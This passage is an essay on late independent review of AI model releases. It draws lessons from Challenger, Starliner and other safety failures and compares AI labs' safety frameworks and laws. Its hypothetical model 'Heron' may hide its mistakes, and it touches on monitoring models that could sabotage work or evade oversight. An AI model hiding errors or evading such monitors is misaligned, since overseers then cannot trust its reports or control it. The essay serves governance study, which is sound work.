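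A lab also has more control over timing. Israel could not delay Hamas's attack while analysts reconsidered, so an objection in the last few hours had little value except as an alarm. If a reviewer raises a serious doubt about Heron the night before launch, the lab can postpone. It may lose money or customers, but it can still act on what it learns. Late dissent should therefore be more useful to a lab than to an agency facing an enemy, as long as the lab is willing to wait. This applies less to harm from internal use, which may already have begun.

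The greatest difference between agencies and labs may be which answer their people want. An intelligence agency does not usually earn more by concluding that a country has weapons than by concluding the opposite. It still faces pressure, as Hart's complaint about Team B shows, and Israeli leaders had reasons to prefer a quiet Gaza because they wanted to concentrate on Iran and the West Bank. But a lab's revenue depends directly on releasing models, and many of the people judging Heron may own shares in the company. If agencies have ignored good dissent without that financial incentive, a lab should expect to find listening harder.

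American agencies also protect some of their dissenters better than a lab usually could. The State Department's analysts did not work for the CIA's director and could record an objection without his approval. At a lab, an engineer who thinks Heron's monitoring is inadequate probably works for someone who wants to launch Heron.

A lab has one considerable advantage over an intelligence agency, because it can experiment on the system it is arguing about. Analysts in 2002 could not look inside Iraq's factories to settle the argument over the tubes. If Heron's developers disagree about whether it hides its mistakes, they can give it another 1,000 tasks with planted errors and count how many it reports.

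## What can an independent review just before launch still change?

If a reviewer asks for Heron to do another 1,000 tasks in launch week, somebody has to delay the launch until the results come in. Spaceflight, military aviation and drug regulation have decades of experience with final reviews, and investigators have reconstructed some of the failures almost minute by minute.

### The night before Challenger

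The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber seals called O-rings should have closed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the evening before against launching. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs that argument from the testimony of those involved.

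The engineers learned on the afternoon of January 27 that the temperature might drop to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and gas had blown past the main seal and left black soot behind it. Cold rubber is stiffer, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the problem to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On a conference call with NASA that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F.

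NASA's managers found weaknesses in the argument. Gas had also got past a seal on a shuttle that launched at 75°F, so temperature wasn't obviously to blame. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he admitted he couldn't quantify the danger. He had been trying since October to get test data that might have let him do so. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch if Thiokol opposed launching.

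Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly kept arguing with photographs of the soot, and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, with a sketch of the joint. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. As Boisjoly remembered it, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

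The most senior people in the launch decision knew nothing about this. Early that evening Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, had decided not to tell the next manager up, Arnold Aldrich, although Reinartz's deputy had advised him to. Around 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich because rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Jesse Moore, the top official in the chain, had not heard of Thiokol's objection when the shuttle launched, and neither had the launch director.

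The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. People have an obvious reason to say after a disaster that they would have prevented it, but NASA's managers had called off a launch only the day before because of crosswinds, so they were able to stop one.

Thiokol's veto failed partly because the company was not independent. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. The engineers' objection wasn't really new. NASA had put a formal constraint on shuttle launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. Challenger's launch-readiness paperwork was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), puts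 more weight on the years before the launch, when engineers and managers came to treat damaged seals as normal.

### Who has to prove what

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, but on January 27 the company's engineers were trying to convince NASA of the opposite. Lund told the commission that he noticed the switch only several days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

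Nobody could have proved that all the joints would fail, because it wasn't true. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them did not fail even on the fatal flight.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that losing the shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a day for warmer weather. Waiting is then worthwhile if it removes more than a 0.1% chance of disaster. On the evidence available that night, nobody could have shown either that the chance was below 0.1% or that it was above 50%. The shuttle therefore stays on the ground if the managers have to prove that the launch is safe, and flies if the engineers have to prove that it is unsafe.

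The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited were weaker evidence than they seemed. A rocket that fails one time in ten has about an 8% chance of completing 24 flights in a row, and none of those launches had been nearly as cold as this one.

Nobody can prove that an AI model is safe, so a lab that required proof would never release anything. Delay alone would have reduced the danger to Challenger, because the weather would have warmed, but a month's delay makes Heron safer only if people use the month to test or repair it. So the people who want to launch should have to produce evidence that the lab specified beforehand, and the launch should wait if they can't.

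NASA already worked this way for some hazards. It had written launch criteria, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched if the 53°F limit had been among them. But whoever writes a limit has to define exactly what it applies to. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that night that nobody had shown the boosters to be safe below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours, however cold the air was. If Heron's launch rule requires the monitoring system to catch 99% of failures without specifying which failures, somebody will have a similar argument in launch week.

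### What NASA built after Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam struck its left wing shortly after launch on January 16. Engineers tried three times to get military photographs of the wing, but mission managers did not think the foam was dangerous and never obtained any. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that engineers had again been required to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

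The board wanted a technical authority that would own the shuttle's safety requirements and decide on every waiver, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint six times under such a system. NASA eventually created separate lines of authority for engineering, safety, and health, each reporting to headquarters without going through project managers. When a decision puts people at risk, these authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, the project manager must accept it, and the people who will bear it, or someone who speaks for them, must consent.

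NASA also wrote a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or register a dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, where they differ and why, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal all the way to NASA's administrator. Requiring a joint document is clever because the person who wants to launch has to state the objection in terms the objector will sign.

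The new system had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both said "no-go" to a shuttle launch because more foam might come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither appealed, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely. Its return doesn't show that Griffin was right, because risky launches usually succeed, but he and everyone else knew exactly what objections he was overruling.

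### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to take astronauts to the space station. Some of its thrusters had failed on both of its test flights without a crew. On its first flight with people aboard, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a while no one could fully control it. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, docked after they and ground controllers got four of the five working again. NASA then had to decide whether to bring them home in the same capsule.

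The decision took eleven weeks. Tests showed that a Teflon part swelled when the thrusters got hot and restricted the flow of propellant, but engineers couldn't predict how much use would cause trouble on the way down. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), NASA's leaders decided on August 24 to send Starliner back empty because of that uncertainty. Nobody had proved that the thrusters would fail, but doubt was enough to rule out a crewed return, as it should have been enough to stop the Challenger launch in 1986.

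Officials called the decision unanimous, and the programme's manager, Steve Stich, said the discussions had been tense but not a shouting match. NASA's own investigators later interviewed 66 people and heard otherwise. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes their report, in which one person remembered yelling in meetings and another said opposing the majority felt like pushing a rock uphill. Some thought NASA was again having to show that the spacecraft was unsafe. Technical teams did not have enough time to study the data. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case one was the meeting that mattered.

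It was also unclear who would decide. NASA had not formally declared the thruster failures a mishap or a close call. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Without one, many employees believed their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

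The dissent procedure seems to have played little part. When asked in August about rumours of formal dissents, officials said there was nothing to dissent from yet because NASA had not reached a decision. This is a gap in the procedure, which protects someone who objects to a decision, even though managers can discourage people for weeks before they make one.

NASA had the same procedure in June, when it launched the crew, and that decision looks much worse. Isaacman (2026), NASA's new administrator, says in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman*, that NASA had never fully understood the earlier thruster failures and that its case for flying was therefore inadequate. Witnesses often said that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Saying no was much easier by August, because everyone had seen the thrusters fail, the astronauts were safe on the station,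 and a SpaceX capsule could collect them.

Starliner's landing did not settle who had been right. A thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent, and the investigators wrote that losing its one remaining backup would have killed a crew. But the backup worked, so Wilmore and Williams would have survived. The failed thruster also had a different design from the ones engineers had argued about all summer. Landing the capsule without the astronauts was a good decision because of what NASA didn't know in August, regardless of how the landing went.

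### Reviews that were too easy to pass or too easy to ignore

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had reached a hot air pipe. It crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case only a couple of years earlier. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

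Nimrods had been flying for more than thirty years by the time BAE wrote the safety case, and the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the work as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that the job was done. The Ministry had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the crash.

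The independent adviser had every opportunity to object but didn't look, so there was no dissent to overrule. An outside reviewer of Heron could fail in the same way if the previous four models had caused no trouble and the lab wanted a signature by Friday.

Biogen, the maker of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. When more data came in, patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly, but the other trial still showed no benefit. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a panel of outside experts review the evidence and put four questions to its 11 voting members.

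| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, on its own, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier study support its effectiveness? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, can the positive trial serve as the main evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

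The FDA approved the drug, aducanumab, in June 2021 on a ground that it had not asked the panel to vote on. Aducanumab clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three members of the panel resigned. A later trial of a similar drug, lecanemab, gave the FDA's reasoning some support, since lecanemab cleared amyloid and modestly slowed patients' decline.

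The votes were public, which probably mattered later. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. So the objections may have helped to limit the effects of a launch they failed to stop. A lab that hosts Heron online could also benefit from a public objection, because customers and regulators would know what to watch for. They could do much less with that information if the lab had published the weights.

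### What a late review needs

In the earlier formula, a review's value depends on d, the chance that the reviewer finds a flaw, and a, the chance that the lab acts on it. These cases suggest what determines each.

The reviewer has to see the raw evidence. Moore and Aldrich, the final reviewers of Challenger's readiness, saw documents from which other people had removed mention of the problem. The reviewer also needs time. Reading Heron's 400 pages of test results at three minutes a page takes 20 hours. If the reviewer gets them on Monday morning and reports on Wednesday evening, she has about four working hours left to check anything.

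Whether the lab acts on her findings depends on what happens if the argument is unresolved when time runs out. In that case, Heron should stay where it is. The lab's leaders may sometimes need to overrule her, but they should have to answer her specific objection in writing and send both the objection and their answer to the board. Griffin's decision in 2006 came close to this standard. Reinartz and Mulloy could avoid it because nothing required them to tell Aldrich about an objection they thought they had dealt with.

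A veto can't make up for missing evidence, judging by the earlier invented figures. If a late reviewer had a veto but saw only a summary, which cut her chance of finding Heron's flaw from 80% to 30%, her review would be worth 4.3. With the test logs and no veto, it would be worth 5.1.

Independence affects a reviewer's chance of finding a flaw and the lab's willingness to act on it. QinetiQ was a separate company but still didn't read the reports. Boisjoly argued harder than anyone, even though he worked for Thiokol, which made the boosters. But he did not have the final say there, and the people who did were thinking about their customer. It is reasonable for a lab to accept facts from anyone who has them and to be stricter about who may sign off.

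### Are late vetoes too costly and too rare?

Stopping a launch at the last minute can be very disruptive and expensive. The August decision to bring the capsule home empty left Wilmore and Williams in space for about nine months instead of eight days, and two other astronauts lost their places on the next flight to make room for them. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts the cost of the flight's problems to NASA at about $200 million, although that covers more than the August decision.

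But people in the room can exaggerate the harm a delay would do. Thiokol's first suggestion on January 27 was to wait until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Mulloy, thinking about what would happen if 53°F became a permanent rule, said NASA might not be able to launch until April. The engineers might have done better to ask for one day and leave the rule for later. Similarly, a reviewer who says "Heron isn't safe to release" invites an argument about the whole project. A chief executive can more easily agree, without losing face, to a request for four days to run these 1,000 tasks.

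Late stops are not rare in general. NASA called off Challenger's launch for crosswinds on January 27, 1986, and in 2021 it called off a Starliner test when 13 of 24 valves stuck during the countdown. Neither decision required courage. Stopping a launch seems to be much harder when someone doubts the argument for it but can't point to a broken part or an agreed limit. If a lab can turn such a doubt into a written limit beforehand, nobody will need courage to raise it.

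A rarely used veto can still be worth having for the doubts that remain. Suppose 2% of a lab's releases have a catastrophic flaw and the final reviewer catches half of them. She will correctly veto one release in 100 on average. If each catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, she prevents an average of 10 units per release. Even if she also wrongly delays one sound release in ten, and each delay does 20 units of harm, the false alarms add only about 2 units per release.

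A lab with five major releases a year would then wait about 20 years for her first correct veto. Long before that, executives would question whether her role was useful, and she might too. The lab could test her by planting a known flaw in a practice safety case and seeing whether she finds it, since it can't judge her by her record of vetoes.

Frequent late stops also wear a team down and leave it in poor condition to judge whether to launch. Isaacman says more than thirty scheduled launch attempts tired the Starliner team and added to the pressure. The Space Review reports that the programme was within six months of a planned launch for 41 months of one five-year period.

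### When should a safety case begin?

The system that brings the Starliner capsule out of orbit was supposed to keep working after any two failures, but it could not. This was a fault in the design almost from the beginning, and nobody identified it until shortly before the 2024 launch, according to the investigators' findings in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). Reviewers could have asked for evidence that the system met this requirement years earlier, at the design stage, when changing it would have been much easier.

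This is the main reason specialists in safety cases dislike writing one just before launch. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. In industries that use them, engineers are meant to start the document when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out most of this practice. In much of the AI work, researchers consider whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and conclude that it is because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. The three authors point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights confirm only part of this.

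In the early part of Heron's safety case, the lab might record why it filtered virology out of the training data, what it expected the filter to achieve, and what risk it thought would remain. A test in launch week could then check a specific prediction. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the work into separate documents, such as one safety case for pre-training and another for deployment, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents during training would address part of this objection, provided that the same argument continued through to release.

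The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers choose the shape of a wing and can calculate how it will perform, whereas nobody chooses most of what a model learns. Good decisions during training are therefore weaker evidence about Heron than good design is about an aircraft, and the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for AI. Their case for starting early still holds, because a lab that can't predict what a model will learn has more reason to write down its expectations and notice when they turn out to be wrong.

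Starting early won't prevent what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the document serves to approve a decision that people have already made. It could even make the problem worse, because someone who has spent a year arguing that Heron is safe will be reluctant to look for flaws in that argument. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would focus on what could go wrong. Some AI researchers have since suggested that regulators should read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

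A hazard log, another tool from the same field, may be more useful here. It is a running list of everything that could cause harm, with what the team has done about each item and what is still unresolved. If someone outside the Heron project kept the log from the first planning meeting, and only that person could close an entry, the reviewer in launch week could start with the open entries and then look at those closed in the past month, rather than starting with 400 pages.

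## Where do the AI labs' rules place challenge?

A reviewer in launch week can do only what the lab's rules allow. Labs publish those rules in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models). A framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, what safeguards each ability requires, and who judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

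Labs began voluntarily writing safety frameworks in 2023. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them. The frameworks typically called for tests during training, before deployment and after release, and all three labs intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. Some of that oversight now exists, but each lab has put it in a different place, and much of it comes after executives have decided.

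### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, relies on a document called a Risk Report. The report covers what the company's models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, what Anthropic has done to prevent this, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic's experts draft the report. The company then asks other employees to look for weak methods, gaps in the reasoning and missing evidence, and usually consults some trusted outsiders. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with its models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust,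 whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors.

Sending the comments with the report matters. In 1986, NASA's most senior managers did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected to the Challenger launch. If Heron were Anthropic's model and an engineer wrote that nobody could monitor it properly, the directors should eventually see her comment, even if the chief executive disagreed with it. But the policy does not require anyone to answer her. Under NASA's formal dissent procedure, the person who wants to launch has to do more, because the two sides write a joint document.

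Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve the report, rather than the chief executive and the officer alone, if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This analysis considers how much danger a release adds to what already exists. For example, the red team got Heron to write hospital-hacking instructions 4 times in 100, while a rival's model already on sale did it 10 times in 100, so someone could argue that releasing Heron adds little danger. This is a sensible place for a veto, because every lab can make the same argument about every other lab. But a chief executive who wanted to avoid the vote could rely mainly on a different argument, so it matters a lot who judges which argument is the main one.

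Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an awkward combination of jobs: approving development and deployment decisions, interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and receiving reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting employees take such reports to at least one other executive, who does not work for the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

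Anthropic also shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version with nearly everyone else. Sharing it this widely may do more good than the formal request for criticism, because in Schulz-Hardt's pilot-selection experiment, groups whose members all had the full facts chose correctly every time. One of the 200 may know about a test run that the experts never heard of. They can only point out the omission if they read the report, which they will have to fit around their other work.

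Earlier versions of the policy gave dissenters a stronger basis for objecting, because they committed Anthropic to safeguards that would keep its own models' risk acceptable, whatever other companies did. The 2026 versions separate what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations mostly ask for a strong argument that a model is safe, without fixing in advance which test results would settle the question. Anthropic argues that if careful labs stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also thinks nobody can yet specify the right tests far ahead. Both points are reasonable, but the change makes a late objection harder to win, because an engineer who could once have pointed to a limit may now have to persuade the chief executive that the argument for safety is weak.

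### Reports that follow the calendar

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Suppose one comes out on March 1 and Anthropic releases a new model, Heron, on March 15. If Heron is not significantly more capable than the models whose risks the company has already analysed, the first Risk Report to cover it may appear as late as September 1. By the time employees comment on that report, customers will have been using Heron for months. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the relevant decisions in March, but the policy does not require anyone to collect criticism at that point.

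If Heron is significantly more capable than those earlier models, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks when it releases the model. For a model that only employees use, the company must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotaging work or automating AI research. Because the 30 days start from that finding rather than from the first day of use, the analysis may come after it would have been most useful. The policy sets out drafting, criticism and approval steps for Risk Reports but does not repeat them for these shorter analyses.

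In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also review any decision to deploy such a model internally that no earlier report covered, and consider whether it still seems reasonable given what the company has learned since. This review can't undo a mistake but might prevent another. NASA waived its own constraint on the shuttle's O-rings for six flights in a row, and each waiver probably looked minor at the time. A report that lists every departure from the safeguards described in the previous one makes such a pattern easier to see. Reporting on a schedule also lets critics work away from launch week, when everyone wants them to hurry. So Anthropic's reports seem better suited to challenging the company's general approach than to stopping a particular model.

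Outside reviewers comment later still. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. If the chief executive approves the September report in late August, their comments will arrive around the beginning of October, more than six months after Heron's launch. Anthropic is working toward having the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. The change would matter most when those two bodies have to give their approval, since otherwise they would still be reading about a decision somebody else had made.

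The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also demand a review at any time. It gained that power, along with the right to approve the reviewers, in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but does not judge whether its conclusions were right.

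### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI ties its decisions more closely to individual models. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a model with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan a release.

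At OpenAI, staff who test a model report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders. The group can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a critic elsewhere in the company can at least find out what the group advised.

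The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under terms that OpenAI settled with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even if the framework would allow the release. This is the closest thing to a late veto in any of the labs' rules. But OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval to launch, so a model ships unless someone intervenes. In the earlier invented example, a veto more than doubled the value of a late review because Heron couldn't ship until the reviewer signed. A committee that has to notice a problem and intervene will probably stop fewer bad launches than one that has to approve every launch, though it will also delay fewer good ones.

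A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The stopping conditions in Heron's pre-mortem served the same purpose. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the case for safety, as Challenger's engineers needed.

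Outsiders have a weaker position. OpenAI "may" seek their views, for example to help the advisory group judge a proposed release. The document covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the concern is models that evade the company's oversight.

### A dissent report before training continues

OpenAI's rules began to apply earlier in development when its models became more dangerous. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1, making Astra the first model with that designation. The designation required OpenAI to have safeguards in place while it was still building the model. OpenAI had already put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the model would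 behave as intended.

The guidelines that OpenAI published later in September would make such a gate routine. A team would have to document why any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model is safe before starting or continuing it. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, someone else would then write a "dissent report", in which they look for holes in the argument and independently estimate the risk. The training team would have to respond. The case would then go to several senior people, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run.

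The dissent report resembles a devil's advocate, but it avoids some of the weaknesses Nemeth found in her experiments. If its author is free to conclude that the risk is low, colleagues learn something when she concludes that it is high. She can also examine the evidence herself, while Nemeth's accomplices could only type lines from a script. And the training team has to reply, so it can't just hear her out, as Thiokol's managers did with their engineers.

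It is less clear how independent she would be. The Chinese wording could mean a member of another team or another member of the same team. If she is on the same team, she might be criticising a run whose success will affect her own bonus. OpenAI could settle this by requiring her to report to someone outside research. It could also attach her unedited report to the file that the senior reviewers see.

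Some of those reviewers have divided interests too. The head of research wants the training run and can also veto it. OpenAI addresses this by holding the senior leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by counting this in their performance reviews. That should make them more careful, but it might also make them reluctant to put their doubts in writing, since a written doubt looks bad after an accident. The guidelines give the board's committee access to the safety documents, and give auditors enough access to check the claims in them.

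Under other parts of the guidelines, a pause doesn't depend on anyone objecting. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately begin its plan for pausing every affected run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. In August, OpenAI described a similar rule for its most serious alarms, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The safety, security and research teams receive these alarms and are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

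Under these limits, OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up something worrying, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to investigate. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the August limits still apply, noticing and deciding can take about a hundred times as long as stopping. An hour is short for a committee, but a model that can break into other companies' systems could do a lot in that time.

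The same Japanese report summarises OpenAI's November account of its safeguards at each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* is organised around research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and watches it closely. After release, it concentrates on misuse and failures that would matter at large scale. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

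Most of these safeguards control the model and do not give people a way to challenge a decision. They can still help a dissenter. An engineer who doubts that Heron is ready for internal use has a stronger case if she can show her managers what the monitors recorded last week.

OpenAI presented the September document as early guidance that it was still putting into practice and expected to change, according to DoNews's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). In August, OpenAI promised to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* so that one set of rules would cover both training and deployment. For now, the dissent report is part of the training guidelines, while the advisory group is part of the release framework. The case for release therefore doesn't have to include a doubt that someone raised in a dissent report during training. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the final case to include every earlier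 dissent report and the training team's answer.

### Google DeepMind and the other companies

Google DeepMind prepares a response plan when a model crosses an alert threshold in testing. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the company periodically tests its models for dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each ability, low enough that a model should cross it before becoming dangerous. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a clause under which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve the response plan, with the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council and two other councils as examples. If a model has reached the dangerous level, the developers write a safety case, and one of these bodies must find it adequate before general release. Google DeepMind also extended these reviews to some large internal deployments of models that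 could greatly accelerate AI research.

An alert threshold has an advantage over a launch date or a calendar because the review begins when the danger appears, possibly during training. But the procedure depends on the tests. If Heron hid its mistakes and none of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered that habit, no alert would bring the problem to a council. The councils are made up of Google's own people and have the authority to refuse, but outsiders can't easily tell how often they do. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's dissent report.

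Other companies have published less about how people may object. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, reviewers from several disciplines examined the remaining risk, and a leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. Microsoft's framework from the same month left the decision to executive officers or their delegates and let employees report concerns anonymously. In August 2025, xAI described "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular risk. A risk owner may know the subject best, but she is also the least likely to report that her own safeguards don't work.

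The table compares the most detailed procedures.

| Procedure | Who makes the case | Who may criticise it | Who decides | Who can overrule | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | In-house experts | Employees and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Every three to six months |
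| OpenAI, release | Staff who test the model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board and its safety committee | Before release, and during development for Critical models |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Training team | Author of the dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Guidelines name nobody, but the board's committee has access | Before reinforcement learning starts or continues |
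| Google DeepMind | Developers | Governance councils | Governance councils | Framework names no higher body | After an alert, before general release and before some internal uses |

The earliest critics in the table are employees, while the people most independent of management sit on boards and trusts, which are usually told last. OpenAI's training guidelines come closest to combining early challenge with authority, but they give the vetoes to executives. No lab lets an outsider who has seen the raw evidence stop a release, although Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's committee could act on what such a person told them.

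### What the law requires before a release

A lab can rewrite a framework it wrote itself. Anthropic introduced five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though most of the changes seem to have been clarifications or additions. Changes need approval from the board, which must first consult the Trust, but no outside body had to agree to these.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. If they change it substantially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of the $500 million that Heron cost in the earlier example, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit probably deters labs more than the money does.

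California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose how far those third parties were involved. It does not require them to use any, so a lab could comply by truthfully reporting that it had no outside evaluation. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach after amendments the governor negotiated. It also requires developers to describe their use of third parties but not to use any.

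The EU Code of Practice goes further by committing signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to their own staff. Developers can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The evaluators have no vote, but a lab that ignored them would have to tell the AI Office, which has been able to impose fines since August 2026. OpenAI's public framework uses the less definite "may", but that does not release OpenAI from the Code, which it signed.

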